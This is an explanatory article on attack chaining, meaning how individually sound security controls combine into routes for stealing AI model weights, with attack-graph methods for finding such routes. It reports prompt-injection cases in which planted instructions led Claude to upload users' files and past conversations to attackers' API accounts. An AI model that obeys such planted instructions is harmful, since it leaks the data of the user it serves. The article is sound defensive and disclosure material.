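# Attack chaining across individually sound security controls

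## Controls, attack chains and the protection of model weights

Attack chaining means combining several weaknesses in a computer system, each tolerable by itself, to compromise the system fully. For example, an attacker might use an employee's stolen password to open a shared folder, find a server login in one of its files, and use that login to reach the data they want. Each step provides what the next one needs, but a reviewer who looked at any one step alone might find nothing alarming.

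Attack chaining is a problem throughout computer security. It has become a concern in AI because a few companies now hold the weights of their most capable models, which criminals and governments have reason to steal. The companies protect these files with many separate measures, but reviewers often check the measures one at a time.

### What a control is, and what an inspection of it establishes

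A control is a measure meant to prevent, limit or detect an attack. It may be technical, like a firewall rule or multifactor authentication (a login that requires something beyond a password, such as a hardware key), physical, like a lock on a door, or procedural, like a quarterly review of who has access to what. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidelines for US federal agencies, defines a *security control* in its glossary as a measure meant both to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and to meet a set of defined security requirements. A control can do one of these without doing the other.

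A company that uses multifactor authentication might have a written requirement that every remote login use a second factor, with the aim that only its own staff can get in. An inspector can check whether the requirement is met in an afternoon by reading the settings and trying to log in without the second factor. Whether the company achieves its aim depends on things the requirement doesn't cover, such as how the help desk treats a caller who claims to have lost a security key, or whether malware on a laptop can use a session that its owner has already opened.

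Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework*, assessors determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". NIST describes its manual of assessment procedures in similar terms, separately mentioning whether controls are in place, meet their objectives and achieve the desired outcomes. Practice has often been narrower. According to section 2.6, *Assurance and Trustworthiness*, of the 2013 edition of NIST's catalog of controls, since superseded, assessors had traditionally worked control by control and recorded a pass or a fail for each. *Testable Controls and Security Capabilities for Continuous Monitoring* (Takamura and Licata, 2025), a NIST draft on automated testing, calls a similar result conformance, meaning that a condition falls within parameters set in advance.

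A control is individually sound if it meets its own written requirement when inspected alone. The NIST catalog uses a light switch on a living-room wall to illustrate how little this may establish. If flipping the switch turns the light on and off, the switch performs to specification. But the test doesn't show whether the switch does anything else or what the wiring behind the wall looks like.

### The stages of an intrusion

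Intrusions into large organizations tend to pass through similar stages. The attacker first gains a foothold, a point of access inside the organization that is often one person's account or device. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) cites the breach of the password manager LastPass, which started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A patch for the flaw had existed for more than two years.

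A foothold usually carries only the permissions of the person whose account or device was compromised. The attacker therefore looks for more privileges, such as an administrator's rights or those of an account that runs an automated process. The attacker can then use those rights to move to other accounts or machines, which is called lateral movement. The attacker alternates between gaining privileges and moving laterally, since each new machine may hold credentials for the next, until one of the machines or accounts gives access to the target.

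A thief also needs to exfiltrate the data, which means copying it out of the organization without authorization. This requires an egress path, a route by which data can leave the network. Every working company has egress paths because its staff send email, browse the web and exchange files with partners. The defender's difficulty is telling theft from this ordinary traffic.

This way of dividing an intrusion comes from the "cyber kill chain" in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defense contractor Lockheed Martin. They adapted "kill chain" from the military, where it means the steps in finding and striking a target. Their chain has seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization (packing malicious code into something deliverable), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (a channel back to the attacker), and actions on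 objectives. The first six lead up to a working presence inside the network. Lateral movement and exfiltration both fall into the last, so a defender protecting a well-guarded target deep inside needs the finer division above.

Hutchins and colleagues concluded from their model that a single mitigation breaks the chain, because the attacker has to complete every phase. They illustrate this with three intrusion attempts from one campaign over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover a previously unknown software flaw in the process. In March the attacker reuses the flaw but changes the packaging and the delivery, so the defenses that worked on those two phases in December are useless. The attempt still fails because at least one other mitigation is in place.

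The example supports the conclusion but also shows its limits. A mitigation breaks only the chain that runs through it, and an attacker who can change two phases between December and March can also look for a route that avoids it. To keep such an attacker from the target, the defender needs to break every route that the attacker could find and has the resources to use, which is a much stronger requirement than breaking one.

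### Why sound controls do not add up to a protected target

Suppose an organization has *n* controls with written requirements R1 through Rn, and its goal G is that an attacker of some stated strength cannot reach the target from outside the organization and steal it. An inspection that passes every control establishes R1 through Rn. The central claim about attack chains is that these requirements, taken together, do not imply G.

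A hypothetical AI company shows how an attacker can steal a model even when every control works as required. Every employee login requires a hardware key. Only researchers can start jobs on the computing cluster. Jobs on the cluster can read the stored models, because researchers need that access to fine-tune them (train them further). The firewall blocks outgoing traffic except to approved services, including one for sharing files with partners. An inspector tests these four controls and passes them all. Then an attacker takes over a researcher's laptop after the researcher has logged in for the day, so the attacker doesn't need the hardware key. The cluster accepts a job from the researcher's account, the job reads a model, and the copy leaves through the file-sharing service, all without breaking any of the four requirements.

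The claim does not establish how often real organizations are in this position, which requires evidence, and it gives no reason to stop testing individual controls. Conversely, *Assurance and Trustworthiness* notes that one or even several controls can fail without affecting the overall protection an organization needs, because other controls may provide the same protection. A list of passes and fails is therefore an imperfect guide to whether an organization is secure. The same NIST text explicitly states that trust in a whole system depends on the interactions among its components, including people, and does not come from assembling trusted components.

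The company could improve its requirements by adding one that no route exists from a researcher's laptop to an outside copy of a model. The requirements would then imply that much of G, but nobody can check the new one by inspecting a single control. The inspector would have to know what the login, the cluster and the firewall each permit and work out what those permissions allow in combination. NIST has moved some way toward this by grouping controls into what it calls a security capability, a set of mutually reinforcing controls with a common purpose. Takamura and Licata build their tests around such groups, and in their method the tester identifies the steps of an attack before choosing which controls to test.

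### Failed controls, missing controls and open paths

After a breach, people tend to say that security failed. This can describe three situations, each of which needs a different kind of checking.

A control fails when it does not meet its own requirement. If a wrong setting at the invented company let some accounts log in with a password alone, the login control would have failed, and an inspector who tested those accounts would have caught it.

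A control is missing when the organization's own standard, or a common baseline for organizations of its type, calls for it and the organization has not put it in place. Suppose the company kept no record of who reads the stored models. RAND lists an access log or audit trail even at the lowest of its security levels, so this control would be missing. Tests of the existing controls would not reveal the omission. The inspector would have to compare the company's controls with a list of those it should have.

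In the case of the stolen laptop session, every control that the company's standard required was present and worked as specified, but the combination still left a path for an attacker. Neither repeating the tests nor comparing the controls with the standard's list would reveal that path. Someone has to trace it from a position where an attacker might plausibly start to the thing the attacker wants.

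The line between a missing control and an open path is not sharp. Once investigators know the route, they can always name a control that would have blocked it (here, perhaps, a cap on the amount of data a job may send out) and attribute the breach to its absence. The distinction is still useful if a control counts as missing only when an inspector working from a checklist could have noticed its absence before anyone knew the route.

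### Model weights and where they sit

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns by training on very large amounts of data, and they encode its abilities. RAND chose to study weights, ahead of training data or source code, because all the expensive inputs go into producing them. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken by newer systems. Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs. According to RAND, the thief needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run the model, which it put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

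Theft also removes the developer's restrictions. A company that serves a model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a copy on somebody else's machines. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) adds that whoever holds the weights can remove the developer's safety training.

Once model weights are copied, the loss is close to irreversible. A company can change a leaked password so that the stolen one stops working, but a copy of the weights keeps working whatever the company does to the original, and the holder can easily make more copies. RAND cites press reports about leaked models from Meta and Mistral, and judges that at least one of these leaks, perhaps both, put a leading model of the day permanently beyond its developer's control. Legal action may slow the spread. The US National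 Telecommunications and Information Administration considers model size and use important to whether takedown requests work, since large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers. Such requests help against a copy on rented machines in a cooperative country, but it is hard to see how they would help against a foreign intelligence service.

The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent than the theft of a small secret. But a developer has to use the weights to earn money from them, and most commercial uses require them to be available online around the clock, so the developer cannot simply store them offline.

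They also have to be in several places. RAND considers five environments:

- **Training**, where the developer produces the weights.
- **Research**, where staff work on trained large models, for example by fine-tuning them.
- **Internal deployment**, where the organization runs the model for its own use.
- **Public service**, where customers send requests over the internet and may be able to fine-tune the model themselves.
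- **Customer premises**, where a separate organization runs the model independently.

Each location that holds weights has its own users, software and egress paths, and on customer premises many of the controls belong to someone other than the developer. A given company may also keep weights in places not on the list. Thiergart reported in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to scale this back.

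### RAND's scale of attackers and security levels

People who discuss weight protection commonly use a scale from the same RAND report, which drew on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system at each level should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions in full and extends the scale to protecting research know-how.

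| Attacker grade | Roughly comparable to | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most such efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and skill but significant access | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
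| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from varied professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

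The wording weakens from "likely" to "plausibly" at the top level, SL5, which RAND judged in 2024 to be out of reach for the time being. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that some were well below that. This was her own impression, because the companies do not publish their levels. Work on SL5 has continued. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national program to reach it, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a first version of detailed requirements.

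RAND defines each level by an outcome and gives a benchmark for it, a list of measures that it estimates to be the minimum for that outcome. From SL3 upward, the benchmarks include a growing number of independent security layers. RAND states that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it warns that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from what a particular organization needs. A company could implement the SL3 measures on its main storage system and still fail to stop a criminal syndicate. RAND gives the example of an organization that has otherwise comprehensive security but keeps another, less secure copy of the weights, from which an attacker can still steal the model.

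## How weaknesses that pass inspection link together

Attackers can also steal an organization's weights when it doesn't keep a less secure copy. The running example from here on is Fernhill, an invented AI developer. It has written requirements for all its controls, and an auditor has just passed the four that matter here.

### Four passed controls at an invented developer

Fernhill trains its staff to recognize phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving away a login or running malicious software. Every quarter it sends them a fake phishing message and requires that no more than 5 percent fall for it. Last quarter 3 percent did, so the auditor passes the control. But an attacker needs only one person. If each employee has a 3 percent chance of falling for a message, independently of the others, then a message to 50 employees catches at least one with probability 1 − 0.97⁵⁰,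 or about 78 percent. The true figure could be higher if the attacker writes a better message than the testers did, or lower if the first employee to spot it warns the rest. If one employee opens a malicious attachment, the attacker can act through that person's logged-in session, but still needs the account to have access to something useful.

The account belongs to a research group whose members can all read the group's code, notes and settings files, because they reuse each other's work. Fernhill requires a manager to approve this access and review it every quarter. The auditor checks for both and finds a signed approval and a recent review confirming that everyone on the list still works in the group. With this account, the attacker can read all the group's shared files. The researchers' accounts cannot open the storage system that holds the weights, so the attacker needs another way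 in.

One of the group's settings files contains a service credential, a login for a program instead of a person. The program tests new models overnight, so its credential can read weight storage. The researchers keep the credential beside the program's other settings because they repair the program themselves. Fernhill requires each account that can read the weights to have a named owner and a documented purpose. Staff must also replace credentials every 90 days and keep them only in places that require a login. The account list, the replacement log and the login page in front of the group's files all indicate to the auditor that staff follow these rules. The attacker can use the credential to read the weights, but still needs a way to get a large file out of the network.

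Fernhill's firewall blocks outgoing traffic except to approved services, one of which is a cloud storage provider that holds the company's ordinary business data. The auditor tests a connection to an unlisted address, which the firewall blocks, and finds an approval on file for every entry on the list. However, anyone can rent an account with the same provider, and the attacker copies the weights into one they have rented.

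| Control | Auditor's question | Evidence that earns a pass | What the attacker gains | What the next step needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing training | Is the test failure rate at or below 5 percent? | Last quarter's rate, 3 percent | One researcher's logged-in session | An account that can read something useful |
| Approval and review of group access | Did a manager approve the access and review it this quarter? | Signed approval, recent review | All the group's files, including a service credential | A login that weight storage accepts |
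| Rules for service credentials | Does each have an owner, a purpose, a recent replacement and a login in front of it? | Account list, replacement log, login page | The ability to read the weights | A permitted route out of the network |
| Outbound firewall | Does it block unlisted destinations, and did someone approve each listed one? | Failed test connection, approval records | A copy of the weights in the attacker's own account | Nothing further |

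Many organizations forbid staff to keep credentials in shared files, and an auditor applying that stricter rule at Fernhill would have recorded a failure. But after the initial deception, the attacker uses permissions that the company deliberately granted.

### Preconditions and results

Each step of an attack has preconditions, which are the things the attacker must already have in order to take it, and results, which are the things the attacker has afterward. Write Pre(a) for the preconditions of a step a, Res(a) for its results, and S for what the attacker has at the start. A sequence of steps a₁, a₂, …, aₖ is a chain if, for every step aᵢ,

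Pre(aᵢ) ⊆ S ∪ Res(a₁) ∪ … ∪ Res(aᵢ₋₁).

Everything a step needs must come from the starting position or from an earlier step. The chain reaches the target if the target is among the results of its steps. This assumes that attackers keep what they gain, but they can lose it when a session expires or an employee changes a password.

At Fernhill, the attacker starts with some staff email addresses and a rented cloud account. Phishing those addresses gives the attacker a session, which allows them to read the group's files and get the credential. Opening weight storage requires both the credential and the session, because the storage system accepts connections only from inside the network. Sending the weights out requires the ability to read them and the rented cloud account. A step can therefore depend on several earlier gains at once, which is one reason people use software to search for chains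 in large networks.

The definition does not mention who owns the systems. At Fernhill, the training staff, the research managers, the storage team and the network team each look after one of the four controls and keep their own records. The storage team's records list the service credential's owner and purpose. The research managers' records list who can read the group's files. To find the link, someone would have to compare the two sets of records and know that the credential is in one of those files.

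The same description helps a defender decide what to change. Fernhill could configure weight storage to accept the credential only from the machine that runs the nightly tests. Opening the storage would then also require control of that machine, which the attacker has not gained. This chain would no longer work, although the auditor's four results would not change.

### Common kinds of link

Many links come from trust between systems. One system trusts another if it acts on the other's messages, such as a confirmation that a user has logged in, without checking them independently. This trust is often transitive. If the payroll system trusts the login server, and the login server accepts password resets from the help desk, then anyone who can deceive the help desk can get into payroll, even though nobody decided that the help desk should control access to payroll.

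Three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used trust relations like these to break into OpenAI in July 2026. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) reports that they combined a flaw in the image-handling software behind OpenAI's public forum with a weakness in its single sign-on, the system that lets people use one login for many services. This gave them control of several employees' ChatGPT accounts, which were connected to the company's internal code. To prove their access without reading anything sensitive, they used an employee's account to propose a change to that code. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) reports that they reached internal systems in under 72 hours. The researchers rate both flaws as critical, so this was not a chain of individually sound controls. But without the trust between the systems, a flaw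 in a public forum would not have threatened internal code.

Employees may also accumulate permissions as they move between teams. If one team lets an employee add suppliers and another lets them approve payments, the employee can pay an invented supplier. A manager approved each permission, but nobody approved the combination. Companies may be reproducing this problem with AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself. Kayne McGladrey, who advises companies on identity risk, told VentureBeat in May 2026 that enterprises were copying human permission sets onto agents, and that an agent sometimes uses far more of those permissions than a person would.

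Shared credentials link systems that may have no other connection. Suppose administrators use the same password on a test server and on the server that holds customer records. The test server contains nothing sensitive, so the company reasonably holds it to a lower standard, which it meets. An attacker who takes the password from the test server can log in to the customer records server. If several people share the account, investigators can't tell from the logs which of them the attacker is impersonating.

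An allowed destination becomes a link in an attack chain when an attacker can use it too, as with Fernhill's cloud provider. *How we contain Claude across products*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes a real case involving Claude Cowork, a desktop product in which Anthropic's model Claude works on a user's files inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one). Cowork could connect only to approved addresses, which included Anthropic's programming interface (API) because the product cannot work without it. Outside researchers placed a file containing hidden instructions and their own access key in the user's folder. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the researchers' Anthropic account. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

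Anthropic concluded that approving an address in effect grants every function reachable through it. It added a filter inside the virtual machine that passes only requests carrying that machine's session token. The filter had to be there because Anthropic's servers cannot tell Cowork's requests apart from those sent by any other customer's program. Anthropic says both that its address check correctly let the traffic through and that the check was the component that failed. By the definition used here, the check was individually sound because it met its requirement, and Anthropic had discovered an open path.

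Cowork also illustrates the confused deputy, a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority for the wrong party. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a story Hardy calls nearly true about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

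Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It was meant to use the customer's authority to write the customer's output and its own special permission to write the statistics, but it had no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and no customer would have one for the billing file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control. They also gave what they describe as the first formal definition, for programming languages, of freedom from confused deputy attacks.

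An AI agent can easily become a confused deputy because it reads instructions and data in the same form. In May 2026 VentureBeat reported that the security company LayerX had found a way for any Chrome extension to send commands to Claude's extension. Claude's extension checked that commands came from the claude.ai website, but not whose code on that page had sent them. LayerX got around Anthropic's first patch within a day.

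Approved exceptions are another common kind of link, and the permission at Tymshare was one. Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when written, but became wrong when the staff later gave the compiler its extra permission. To foresee this, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Exceptions can go wrong in the same way today. A firewall team may let a supplier connect to one test machine for six months, with a signature and an expiry date. In the third month, engineers install a tool on that machine that can reach production systems. An auditor will find the exception in order, but the person who signed it did so before the tool was installed.

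### When secure components make an insecure system

Research on composing secure systems has shown that a system can be insecure even when each component is mathematically proven to meet strict requirements. Tightening Fernhill's fairly loose requirements therefore may not make the whole system secure, even with such proofs.

Much of this research concerns noninterference. Suppose that some users of a system may see secrets and others may not. The system has noninterference if nothing that the privileged users enter makes any difference to what the others can observe. A small device illustrates how the property can disappear. It takes two secret bits, *a* and *b*, and generates a random bit *r*. It sends *r* out on a secret line and publishes

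p = a ⊕ b ⊕ r,

where ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Because *r* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so is *p*, whatever the secret bits are. People who see only the public line learn nothing about *a* or *b*.

Now add a second component that copies a secret input to a secret output. It has no public line, so by itself it cannot reveal anything to the public either. Connect the two so that *r* goes into the copier and the copy returns to the device as *b*. Then *b* equals *r*, and

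p = a ⊕ r ⊕ r = a.

The public line now shows the secret bit *a*. Both components work as they did before, but the device's security proof assumed that whoever supplied *b* did not know *r*, and the new wiring made that assumption false.

This kind of wiring, in which a component's output returns to it as input, is called feedback. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, examined when the property still holds after components are joined. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that it holds if there is no feedback. They also gave a method for joining components that preserves the property when there is feedback.

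Another approach is to require a stronger property of each component. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) compares how several security properties hold up under different ways of joining two systems. In a cascade, one system's outputs feed the other without feedback. If both systems have generalized noninterference, a version of noninterference for systems whose behavior is not fully predictable, their cascade has it too. With feedback, the result depends on the particular systems. If both systems have a stronger property, separability, the combined system has it with or without feedback. A system is separable if anything that can happen on its secret side can happen together with anything that can happen on its public side. The device above is not separable, since anyone who could see *a*, *b* and *r* could calculate *p*. But separability is a demanding requirement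 for a system whose secret and public sides must work together, such as a public service that runs on secret weights.

Some less demanding properties also survive when systems are combined. McCullough's *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) describes one called restrictiveness, which limits what users can infer about sensitive information, and shows that joining restrictive systems produces another restrictive system. Mantel's *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (2002) adds that a combined system can have security properties that nobody proved for its parts. For example, a system whose secret and public components have no physical connection satisfies most properties of this kind.

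McLean also explains that testers cannot establish these properties by checking a system's outputs one at a time, because the properties concern the whole set of behaviors that the system can show. Suppose the device's random generator breaks and always produces 0. Every output is still one that the working device could have produced, so a tester who compares individual outputs with the specification will find no error. But *p* now equals a ⊕ b, so the public can see whether the two secret bits differ.

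These theorems are about formal models and do not transfer directly to a company. Fernhill's chain has no feedback, but the theorem of Zakinthinos and Lee does not show that the chain is secure, because it applies only to components that have noninterference. Fernhill's controls were never meant to have it, since the research group was supposed to be able to read its own files, including the credential. In practice, a result about one component depends on assumptions about what the other components will send it. Fernhill's storage team assumed that only the nightly program would present its credential, and no one checked whether the research group's file permissions were consistent with that assumption.

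### Three flaws in Claude.ai

In March 2026 the company Oasis Security disclosed a small attack chain that shows several of these links in a real product. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes three flaws in Claude.ai, the website where people use Claude, and the related site claude.com.

The first weakness concerned links that open a new chat with a message already filled in. An attacker could hide part of the message from the user, and Claude would still process it when the user pressed Enter. This is a form of prompt injection, which means placing unauthorized instructions in text that a model reads. By itself, the weakness let an attacker influence one chat, but the attacker still had to get someone to open the link and had no way to collect what Claude found.

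The attack again sent data out through Anthropic's API. Claude.ai runs code in an isolated environment with restricted network access, but the environment allowed connections to the API, which accepts file uploads. A request with an attacker's key could upload a file to the attacker's account. This permission exposed nothing by itself, because someone first had to get Claude to make the upload.

The remaining flaw was an open redirect, a web address that forwards visitors to any other address without checking the destination. Google's advertising system validated links by site name, so an attacker could buy a search ad that displayed a genuine claude.com address but sent visitors elsewhere. The redirect gave the attacker a convincing lure but no access to anyone's data.

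Together, the three weaknesses were enough to steal private conversations. A user who clicked on the ad would open a chat containing a hidden instruction. After the user pressed Enter, Claude would search the user's past conversations for sensitive material, save it to a file and upload the file to the attacker's account. Luz notes that this worked in a default session, without any added tools or connections to other services.

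Anthropic fixed the prompt injection, which was enough to break this chain. The other two flaws were still "being addressed" according to Luz, whose page Oasis last updated in May 2026, and TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* also reports one patch and two fixes in progress. As long as the API accepted other people's keys, an attacker who found another way to give Claude instructions could still use the API to take data out.

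Claudy Day is only partly an example of sound controls combining badly. The hidden text and the open redirect were ordinary defects, and an inspector who tested for either would have found it. The network restriction is more like Fernhill's firewall, because it allowed only the connections it was supposed to allow.

Anthropic had also been warned about that route earlier. The security researcher Johann Rehberger described it in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* and reported it to the company in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability, then told Rehberger after he published that such reports were in scope. In January 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) described how the security company PromptArmor had used the same permitted address to take files out of Cowork. Two months later, Claudy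 Day became the third published attack to use it.

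## How attack graphs are built and searched

To find Fernhill's chain, someone would have to compare records that four teams keep separately. A company with thousands of accounts and machines has too many records to compare by hand, so security researchers have developed programs that do it with attack graphs. An attack graph maps the steps an attacker could take in a given system and shows what each step requires and what it gives the attacker.

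### Conditions, actions and routes

Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, define an attack graph as a compact representation of all the paths on which an intruder reaches a goal. Most current versions have two kinds of node. A condition is something that may be true, such as "the attacker has a researcher's session", and an action is a step an attacker can take. In the notation already used for chains, an arrow leads from every condition in Pre(a) to the action a, and from a to every condition in Res(a). The analyst marks the target t and the set S of conditions that hold at the start.

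Attackers can take an action only if they have all its preconditions, so an action is an AND node. They gain a condition as soon as any action that produces it succeeds, so a condition is an OR node. MulVAL, one of the best-known programs for generating attack graphs, follows this scheme. It draws actions as circles and the attacker's privileges as diamonds, as Zhang, Ou and colleagues explain in *An empirical study of a vulnerability metric aggregation method*. MulVAL's graphs also have nodes for facts about the configuration, such as which machines can connect to each other.

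Suppose an attacker can steal Fernhill's weights by another route. An outside supplier maintains software on the machine that runs the nightly tests, using a remote login that Fernhill has approved. An attacker who steals that login can control the machine and read the weights through the test program. In the graph below, actions are in parentheses and everything else is a condition.

```
staff email addresses              stolen supplier login
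          |                                  |
 (phish a researcher)             (log in for maintenance)
          |                                  |
 researcher's session             control of test machine
     |         |                             |
     |   (read group's files)                |
     |         |                             |
     |   service credential                  |
     |         |                             |
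 (open weight storage)            (read via test program)
          |                                  |
          +-----> able to read weights <-----+
                           |
                           |     rented cloud account
                           |              |
                      (upload to rented account)
                                  |
                     copy of the weights outside
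```

The attacker can reach "able to read weights" by either of two arrows, but needs both the session and the credential to open weight storage. An attack path is a set of actions that gets the attacker from the start to the target, with no unnecessary actions. The phishing path has four actions, the supplier path has three, and both include the upload.

The graph also shows a limit of the repair suggested earlier. Making weight storage accept the credential only from the test machine would not block the supplier path, because the attacker controls the test machine on that path.

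### From network data to a graph

A program that generates attack graphs needs a description of the system that includes which machines can connect to each other, which software flaws each machine has, who has which permissions, and which systems trust which others. Much of this information already exists. Firewall settings determine the connections, and vulnerability scanners (programs that check machines for known flaws) list the flaws. Zhang and colleagues scanned seven Windows servers at Kansas State University every day, looked up each reported flaw in the National Vulnerability Database (a public US catalog), and converted the results into MulVAL's input format.

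The program also needs rules about what attackers can do. One rule might be that if a service has a remotely exploitable flaw and the attacker can connect to it, then the attacker can run code on the machine hosting it. Whenever the data satisfy the "if" part of a rule, the program adds an action to the graph, with the "then" part as its result. That result may satisfy the "if" part of another rule. For example, running code on one machine may let the attacker connect to machines they could not reach before. The program continues until no rule adds anything new.

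*Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) gives a small example with a workstation, a file server and a database server. An attacker at the workstation wants full control of the database server. A firewall lets the workstation use some older file-transfer and remote-login services on the servers. The attack graph contains a direct path of three actions and two paths through the file server, one of four actions and one of five. Blocking one of the login services on the file server removes one of the longer paths, but the direct path remains. All three paths end with the same flaw in a program on the database server, so repairing it would keep the attacker from full control, although the attacker could still get in as an ordinary user.

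Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole network and tries every route. This is a reasonable precaution when a defender can't tell what a particular attacker knows. Under this assumption, a path in the graph shows only that an attack is possible and doesn't predict that it will happen.

### A Siemens design for water treatment plants

*An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs with a Case Study on Siemens* (Miranda, Banjar and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a Siemens reference design for water treatment plants. The design divides the network into office, buffer, building control and central plant zones. A front firewall separates the office from the buffer zone, and a back firewall separates the buffer zone from the equipment that runs the plant.

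The researchers described the devices and their connections in a structured file. They matched the devices to Siemens's security advisories using a list of product names that they had compiled by hand. Rules then converted each flaw's catalog entry into preconditions and consequences. From a starting device chosen by the analyst, the program does the following:

1. It checks whether the attacker can use a flaw on the current device to gain more privileges.
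2. It lists the devices connected to the current one.
3. It compares the attacker's privileges with the preconditions of each flaw on those devices.
4. It moves the attacker to any device with a usable flaw and repeats the process from there.

In the original design, an attacker who exploited a flaw in the front firewall could take over the buffer zone but go no further. The researchers then introduced a configuration mistake in the back firewall, and the attacker reached controllers in the building zone. A similar weakness in a network switch gave the attacker access to the central plant zone too. When the researchers instead removed the flaw in the front firewall, no path remained from outside to the plant equipment.

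Keeping firewalls and gateways patched protects everything behind them only from attackers who start outside. Miranda and colleagues conclude that this patching is enough to protect everything behind those devices, but in another of their scenarios, the attacker starts from a compromised controller at a remote station and reaches two other stations without passing through the front firewall.

Their program also treats a device as a barrier if it has no flaw the attacker can exploit. Fernhill's firewall had no flaw, and the weights left through it as permitted traffic, so such a search would miss both of Fernhill's paths. The researchers plan to model firewall settings explicitly.

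### Keeping the graph to a manageable size

Early attack graphs grew too fast to be useful for large networks. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, Swiler and Phillips (1998) at Sandia National Laboratories proposed a system to find the attack paths with the highest chance of success or the lowest cost to the attacker. The system took as input a database of common attacks broken into small steps, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker (Swiler, *A graph-based network-vulnerability analysis system*). Each node in the graph represented a stage of an attack.

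In the early 2000s, red teams (people hired to test a system by attacking it) drew attack graphs by hand. Sheyner, Haines and colleagues, in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (2002), judged this impractical beyond about a hundred nodes and automated it with model checking. A model checker explores the states a system can reach and looks for violations of a stated rule. Here the rule is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens, for example that an attacker never obtains the weights. Every sequence of events that violates the rule is an attack.

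In this approach, each node describes the state of the whole network. If an attacker may or may not have gained each of *n* things, the graph can have up to 2ⁿ states. Li and Hale (2025), in *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, measured this growth on a network of 150 computers, about a fifth of them vulnerable, where an attacker could break into servers from the internet and then into the workstations behind them. The graph had 5,859,375 states and 56,640,625 arrows, and took up 13.5 gigabytes.

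The total number of states in the network is the product of the number of states in each group of machines. A vulnerable server with two vulnerable workstations behind it has five states: either the server is safe, or the attacker controls it along with neither, one, the other or both of the workstations. If there are nine such groups and a tenth with only one vulnerable workstation, which has three states, the network has 5⁹ × 3 = 5,859,375 states. The number of arrows also fits this arrangement exactly. Li and Hale's computing cluster took about 137 seconds with two machines. Adding more machines made it slower because the program had to merge the partial graphs.

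Paul Ammann and colleagues proposed a way around the problem in 2002. Their assumption, known as monotonicity, is the one already made for chains: attackers keep what they gain. The order of independent steps then no longer matters, and the program doesn't have to record every combination. It only has to record which conditions the attacker can ever achieve. It can start with K₀ = S and repeatedly calculate

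Kᵢ₊₁ = Kᵢ ∪ {results of every action a with Pre(a) ⊆ Kᵢ}

until nothing changes. At Fernhill, the attacker gains the researcher's session and control of the test machine in the first round, the credential and the ability to read the weights in the second, and a copy outside in the third. Each round except the last adds at least one condition. With *c* conditions and *m* actions, the program therefore makes at most about *c* × *m* checks. In the network that Li and Hale tested, it would have to mark 29 machines as reachable instead of listing almost six million states.

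When the assumption that attackers keep everything they gain fails, for example because one step crashes a server that a later step needs, the program may report a path that doesn't work. But it usually won't miss a path that does. If an attacker who keeps everything can't reach the target, then one who sometimes loses things can't either, unless some action works only when the attacker lacks something.

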